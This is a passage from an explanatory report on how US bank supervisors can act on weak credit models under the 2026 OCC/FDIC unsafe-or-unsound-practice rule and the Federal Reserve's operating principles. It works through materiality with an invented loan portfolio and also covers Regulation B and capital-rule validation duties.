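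The company expected a slight increase in loans with high ratios. According to Fannie Mae's *Financial Supplement Q4 and Full Year 2018* (2019), loans with ratios above 45% made up 10% of its purchases in 2017, 19% in the last quarter of that year and 25% in 2018. Rising interest rates increased borrowers' payments over the same period, so the rule change can't explain the whole increase. In January 2018, Fannie Mae's *DU version 10.2 coming March 17* (2018) announced a change to the model to limit combinations of risks on the same loan. Only six months had passed since the company lifted the overlay, too little time to learn much from defaults, and it based the change on the profile of the loans it had received. That autumn, Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2018) announced another adjustment to the model and the return of a savings requirement for some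 refinancing loans with ratios above 45%.

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages, had a similar experience with expert review. From 2013, its automated scorecard sent borrowers with credit scores below 620 and debt-to-income ratios above 43% to a human underwriter. FHA removed the rule in August 2016. Almost a quarter of the home-purchase loans it insured in fiscal year 2018 had debt-to-income ratios above 50%, the highest share since 2000. FHA (2019) told lenders that removing the rule had contributed to a significant increase in high-risk loans, and in March 2019 it began sending some of these loans back to human underwriters. Both cases show how quickly the mix of loans can change after a limit is removed, but neither institution published default rates that would show whether its overlay had prevented losses.

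A credit model may be withdrawn for reasons other than failure. On 1 March 2026, the Small Business Administration (SBA) stopped using a FICO score to screen loans of up to $350,000. *SBA to Eliminate SBSS Scoring System, 7(a) Connect Call on Tues 1/20* (Coleman, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that it wanted to let lenders use their own scoring models and to streamline small loans. SBA now requires the borrower's operating cash flow to be at least 1.10 times its debt payments. A lender may use its own model to assess credit history if its federal regulator permits the model and the lender also uses it for similar loans without a guarantee.

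Too much caution can also hurt a lending business. In the third quarter of 2025, the machine-learning models used by Upstart, an online lending marketplace, responded to economic signals by approving fewer loans and raising interest rates. Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) reports that the share of applications that became loans fell from 23.9% to 20.6%. The chief executive conceded that the model had perhaps overreacted, but preferred that to a model that underreacts. Lending came to $2.9 billion, below the $3.3 billion that analysts had expected, according to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025), and the share price fell by almost 15%. Upstart changed its calibration method and expected to halve the unwanted monthly swings in approvals.

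Euro-area supervisors have imposed many such restrictions themselves. Beyer and Kund counted 267 inspections between 2014 and 2020 that ended in a restriction. A supervisor could, for instance, order a bank to multiply its PDs by a fixed factor until it repaired the model. Together, these restrictions forced banks to hold tens of billions of euros in extra capital.

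## When a supervisor can act on a weak credit model

A US supervisor can order a bank to repair a credit model only if it shows that the bank broke a law or that the bank's handling of the model puts its finances at risk. Departing from the 2026 guidance is not enough by itself. A joint rule in effect since 2 November 2026 sets out what the OCC and the FDIC must show, while the Federal Reserve applies its own standards.

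### What force the guidance has

An agency normally has to adopt a regulation to bind banks, usually after publishing a proposal and taking comments. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies write in the April guidance that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Under a footnote, they can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from "insufficient management of model risk".

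The footnote also cites 2021 regulations in which each agency promised not to criticize banks for departing from guidance. The 2011 guidance was therefore formally unenforceable for years before the agencies replaced it.

Suppose a bank sets its loan reserve with a probability-of-default model and has never compared the predictions with actual defaults. An examiner can cite the guidance to explain why the comparison is useful, but to require it, the examiner has to show what the bank could lose without it or find a law that mandates it.

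### The rule of August 2026

The phrase "unsafe or unsound practice" comes from the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. When a bank engages in such a practice, the agencies can order it to stop, and in some cases fine it or end its deposit insurance. Congress never defined the phrase. Some courts have relied on a description that John Horne, then chairman of the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, gave Congress in 1966. He described imprudent conduct whose "possible consequences" include abnormal risk or loss.

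The OCC and the FDIC issued a stricter definition on 27 August and published it in the Federal Register (2026). An unsafe or unsound practice now has to meet two conditions:

- **Imprudence.** The bank did something, or failed to do something, "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation".
- **Harm.** The conduct has materially harmed the bank's financial condition, or is likely to do so if it continues. A likely material risk of loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund, which protects depositors when banks fail, also counts.

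Harm to financial condition means losses or other negative effects on capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. Damage to a bank's reputation counts only if it affects the bank's finances.

The test for a matter requiring attention (MRA), a formal finding that a bank must correct, is easier to meet. The examiner must still show imprudence, but the harm need only be one that "could reasonably be expected to" occur under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions. An examiner can also issue an MRA for an actual violation of a banking or banking-related law, without showing material harm.

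The agencies illustrate the MRA test with Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. They write that throughout 2022 examiners could have considered a large rise in interest rates reasonably foreseeable, and could have issued an MRA because the bank was vulnerable to such a rise.

For a credit model, the corresponding condition is a downturn. The 100 large loans in the invented portfolio have a predicted PD of 2%, a true PD of 6% and an asset correlation of 10%. About one year in six is at least one standard deviation worse than average. In a year one standard deviation worse than average, the loans would lose about $19.2 million, while the model's PD implies a loss of $6.7 million for the same year. That $12.5 million gap is larger than the $8 million shortfall in expected losses, and an examiner could cite it if the facts made such a downturn reasonably foreseeable.

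Some commenters wanted "likely" to mean a chance of at least 51%, and others wanted "material" defined as a dollar amount or a percentage of capital. The agencies declined, saying such figures would give a false sense of precision. Examiners must instead use "objective facts and sound reasoning" and tell the bank the basis for a finding.

### A loss is not enough

The agencies plan to train examiners not to base a finding on harm alone. A bank that tested its large loans carefully and then had an unlucky year was not imprudent, however much it lost. To issue an MRA over the $8 million shortfall, an examiner has to identify something the bank should have done differently.

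That could be difficult. The obvious candidate is a comparison of predicted and actual losses by loan size, but neither version of the guidance calls for weighting errors by balance. If most banks don't make the comparison, the bank can argue that it met generally accepted standards. The agencies refused to publish a list of those standards and agree that a bank need not match the best practices examiners see at its peers. But they reserve the right to find a widespread practice imprudent.

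An examiner would have a stronger case on underwriting, which the agencies use as an example of a potentially unsafe practice. Few bankers would defend approving $5 million loans based mainly on a model fitted to very few loans of that size.

### Observations that a bank may ignore

If a weakness falls short of an MRA, the examiner can make a supervisory observation. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the bulletin that announced the rule, explains that management doesn't have to take an observation to the board and the bank doesn't have to act on it. Examiners can't demand an action plan, track whether the bank makes changes, or turn the observation into an MRA just because the bank has ignored it for several years.

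Supervisors can issue a matter requiring attention (MRA) if circumstances change enough to meet the test, for instance if the bank triples its lending in the range where its model is weak. They may also use the facts behind an observation when they rate the bank, so ignoring one carries some risk.

### The Federal Reserve's standards

The Federal Reserve did not join the rule. Its staff follow *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, a memo of 21 April by the two heads of its supervision division (Guynn and Williams, 2026). To issue an MRA over a threat to a bank's safety, staff must find that a deficiency has significantly harmed the bank's financial condition, or would create "a significant probability of significant harm" if the bank didn't fix it in time. An enforcement action requires an "abnormal probability of abnormal harm", where abnormal means substantially higher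 than normal or significant. An earlier Federal Reserve standard for the most urgent findings covered matters with "the potential to pose significant risk", as well as repeat criticisms that a bank had neglected.

Unlike the OCC and the FDIC, the Federal Reserve wants its staff to use the tools they have to estimate how probable and how severe the harm would be, with enough evidence to make the estimate plausible. A good validation report already contains most of what they need. For example, if six of the 100 large loans have defaulted, the data are consistent with an expected loss of $5 million to $23 million a year, compared with the model's estimate of $4 million.

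Under the memo, staff will also presumptively treat a deficiency as an observation if the bank identifies it and promptly starts a reasonable repair. For example, a bank would normally avoid an MRA if its validators discovered the error on large loans and it then sent those applications to credit officers. Commenters suggested that the OCC and the FDIC stop basing MRAs on a bank's internal audit findings, but the agencies did not adopt the idea.

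Federal Reserve staff must also close a finding as soon as the bank has fully fixed the problem, without waiting to see whether the fix lasts. This rule works better for a missing report than for a PD model, because defaults on new loans take a year or more to appear. Examiners will usually close a finding on a recalibrated model before anyone knows whether the new PDs are right. If the PDs are wrong, the examiners have to issue a new finding.

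These standards are easier to reverse than a regulation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) notes that the Federal Reserve could adopt them without the formal process for making rules. According to PYMNTS's *Capitol Hill Examines Rulemaking as Nonbanks Gain Ground*, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said the Federal Reserve was considering a rule on the same subjects. It does not appear to have proposed one by early December.

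### How much capital makes $8 million material?

Guynn and Williams give two examples of clearly significant losses, one that leaves the bank less than "well capitalized" and one that causes a large outflow of cash within a short time. The capital test is easier to apply to the invented portfolio.

To be well capitalized, a bank must meet several ratios, including tier 1 capital (mostly shareholders' equity) of at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets, which are its assets adjusted for riskiness. The table shows three banks that hold the invented portfolio and start with a tier 1 ratio of 10%. Each then adds the missing $8 million to its reserve, which reduces its capital by the same amount before tax. The smallest bank owns only the portfolio, and the loans count in full toward its risk-weighted assets.

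| Risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital | $8 million as a share of capital | Tier 1 ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $698 million | $70 million | 11.5% | 8.9% |
| $3 billion | $300 million | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| $30 billion | $3 billion | 0.3% | 10.0% |

All three remain above 8%. Even the smallest bank would fall below 8% only if it had started with less than about $64 million of capital, a ratio of 9.1%. A bank can therefore lose more than a tenth of its capital and still pass this test.

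The test is only one way to show significant harm, and the OCC and the FDIC also count harm to earnings. A bank with $1 billion in assets that earns 1% on them makes $10 million a year, so $8 million would take most of its annual profit. The error also recurs, because a bank that prices the large loans at a PD of 2% undercharges by 1.6% of $500 million, or $8 million, every year. Both MRA tests cover what will happen if the bank doesn't correct the problem. On a sensible reading, the shortfall is material for the bank with $70 million of capital, arguable for the one with $300 million, and probably immaterial for the one with $3 billion.

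Under the August rule, the OCC and the FDIC must also tailor their findings to the risks from a bank's size, complexity, activities and capital structure. As those risks rise, the threshold for material harm falls, and examiners look more closely at particular business lines. So an examiner at the $30 billion bank could compare the $8 million with the results of its business-lending unit. But the agencies would not count harm to narrow products that are immaterial to the bank as a whole.

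The threshold is higher for community banks, so a percentage fall in capital that is material at one of the largest banks may not be material at a community bank. One commenter objected that this would allow small banks to take more risk relative to their size, and another called it counterintuitive, but the agencies kept the approach. The April guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, where an $8 million error in a credit model hardly matters. The same error could wipe out a year's profit at a small bank, but the guidance generally doesn't apply there and an MRA requires proportionately more harm.

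### Three findings compared

Suppose an examiner reviews the bank with $70 million of capital and finds three problems. The developer's file doesn't explain why 40 loans are missing from the development data. Nobody has tested the model on loans above $500,000. The bank still uses a PD of 2% for its 100 large loans, although six of them defaulted last year and the model predicted two.

| Finding | OCC or FDIC | Federal Reserve |
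|---|---|---|
| Missing documentation | Observation | Observation |
| Untested input range | Observation, unless evidence links the gap to material harm | Observation, unless staff can plausibly estimate a significant loss |
| Understated losses on large loans | Probably an MRA | Probably an MRA, unless the bank found the error itself and is repairing it |

The agencies no longer want examiners to dwell on faults like missing documentation, but such a fault could hide a more serious one. If the 40 missing loans turn out to be large ones that defaulted, the developer removed the evidence that the PD of 2% was too low. The examiner should therefore ask for the list of loans, even if the gap justifies only an observation.

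An untested range raises a concern about what might happen, and the OCC and the FDIC write in the Federal Register that speculative concerns should not support an MRA. The examiner can make the concern concrete by asking the bank to run the model on loans of $500,000 and $5 million. If both get a PD of 2%, and the bank has $500 million of loans in that range, the examiner can estimate the possible loss. The agencies also write that they would consider compensating controls for weaknesses in computer security. By the same logic, the missing test matters much less if a credit officer independently reviews every loan above $500,000.

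For the large loans, the examiner has actual defaults as evidence, and the bank's decision to keep using the 2% supports a finding of imprudence. Whether this is also an unsafe or unsound practice depends on whether material harm is "likely", and six defaults alone may not be enough to show that.

There may be a second route to an MRA. Banks file quarterly financial statements, known as Call Reports, with the agencies. The OCC and the FDIC treat an inaccurate Call Report as grounds for an MRA if the effect on the bank's books is "more than minimal", which they describe as a lower threshold than "material". An understated reserve could qualify. But a reserve is an estimate, so the examiner would have to show that the bank broke the accounting or reporting rules, not just that its estimate was wrong.

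### Rules that do require validation

A few regulations make validation a legal duty. The most demanding are the capital rules for the largest and most international banks, broadly those with at least $700 billion in assets or $75 billion in cross-border activity. These banks use their own estimates of PD, LGD and EAD in one calculation of their required capital. They must continually validate the systems behind those estimates, covering conceptual soundness, monitoring with benchmarking, and outcomes analysis with back-testing. They must also document the systems and periodically stress test them. If such a bank has never back-tested its PDs, an examiner can cite a regulation instead of guidance.

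The duty to validate internal credit models for capital calculations will probably end if a final rule stops banks from using the models for that purpose. The agencies proposed such a rule in 2023 but did not adopt it. A revised version was under discussion in June 2026, when *New Basel endgame rules will make banks competitive in mortgages again* (Wiener, 2026) described its likely effects on home lending.

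Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, applies to lenders of every size. To meet its definition of an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" credit scoring system, a lender must base the system on data about creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, validate it with accepted statistical methods, and revalidate it periodically so that it keeps its predictive ability.

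A lender has to meet the standard only if it uses an applicant's age as a predictive factor in a score, and even then it may not count old age against anyone. Regulation B imposes no general duty to validate a model that leaves age out. A model with a good AUC could probably meet the standard even if it understated losses on large loans. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed changes to Regulation B in November 2025, but they concerned other matters, such as lending policies that affect groups unequally, and the scoring standard appears to remain in place.

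The OCC and the FDIC intend to issue an MRA for a breach of either rule only if they consider the violation substantive. A violation is substantive if it is systemic or part of a pattern, does more than minimal harm to the bank's finances, records or customers, requires more than minimal repayments, or involves misconduct by insiders. For lesser violations, the agencies can require correction and take any other legally required steps. They also won't issue MRAs for violations of federal consumer financial law at banks with more than $10 billion in assets, where the CFPB is the main supervisor. An OCC examiner at a $40 billion bank therefore couldn't use an MRA to enforce Regulation B's scoring standard.

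### Are weak controls an early sign of losses?

The agencies justify the new limits mainly by saying that examiners were spending too much time on paperwork. The Federal Reserve reviewed its outstanding MRAs and found that many were about deficiencies in procedure or documentation that did not threaten the bank's safety. The OCC expects the rule to save banks more than $100 million a year, partly because they will need fewer consultants. Both agencies argue that boards and examiners will pay more attention to the risks that cause failures. American Action Forum, a think tank, supports the rule but warns that it will achieve little unless the agencies also change how their supervisors work.

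Sanneh (2026) reported in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* that the rule also moves responsibility from examiners to banks. Critics who wrote to the agencies argued that weak policies and procedures are early signs of financial trouble, and that supervisors who wait until material harm is likely will often be too late. The agencies replied that the critics had not demonstrated this link and that it was inconsistent with supervisory experience. But they gave no figures from that experience, so neither side has shown much evidence.

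Beyer and Kund's study of euro-area inspections gives some support to both sides. Only severe findings led to the capital add-ons, which favors concentrating on serious problems. But those findings were linked to poor data handling, which suggests that weak controls and serious model faults often occur together.

Both sides also cite the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. The OCC and the FDIC see it as a reason for supervisors to concentrate on material financial risks. In *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*, Campbell (2026) reported in September that Bowman saw early findings from a new review of the failure as support for changing how Federal Reserve supervisors report. But in 2022 the bank had changed the assumptions in its interest-rate model in a way that made its risk look smaller. An examiner who challenged those assumptions would have been criticizing both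 a model control and a material financial risk.

The critics' argument is fairly strong for credit models, because defaults take time to appear. A reviewer can find a flat PD on large loans in an afternoon, whereas the bank might make many more underpriced loans before defaults revealed the error. The OCC concedes that the narrower MRA standard could delay the discovery of risks and, in extreme cases, contribute to a bank's failure, though it thinks this is unlikely.

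Most gaps in model files never cost a bank anything, and a board that receives thirty minor findings may overlook the one that matters. Under the MRA test, an examiner can still act before losses occur, but must connect the weakness to a plausible loss. For a credit model, that requires obtaining the balances and PDs of individual loans and calculating the potential loss, which takes more time and skill than noting that a test is missing.
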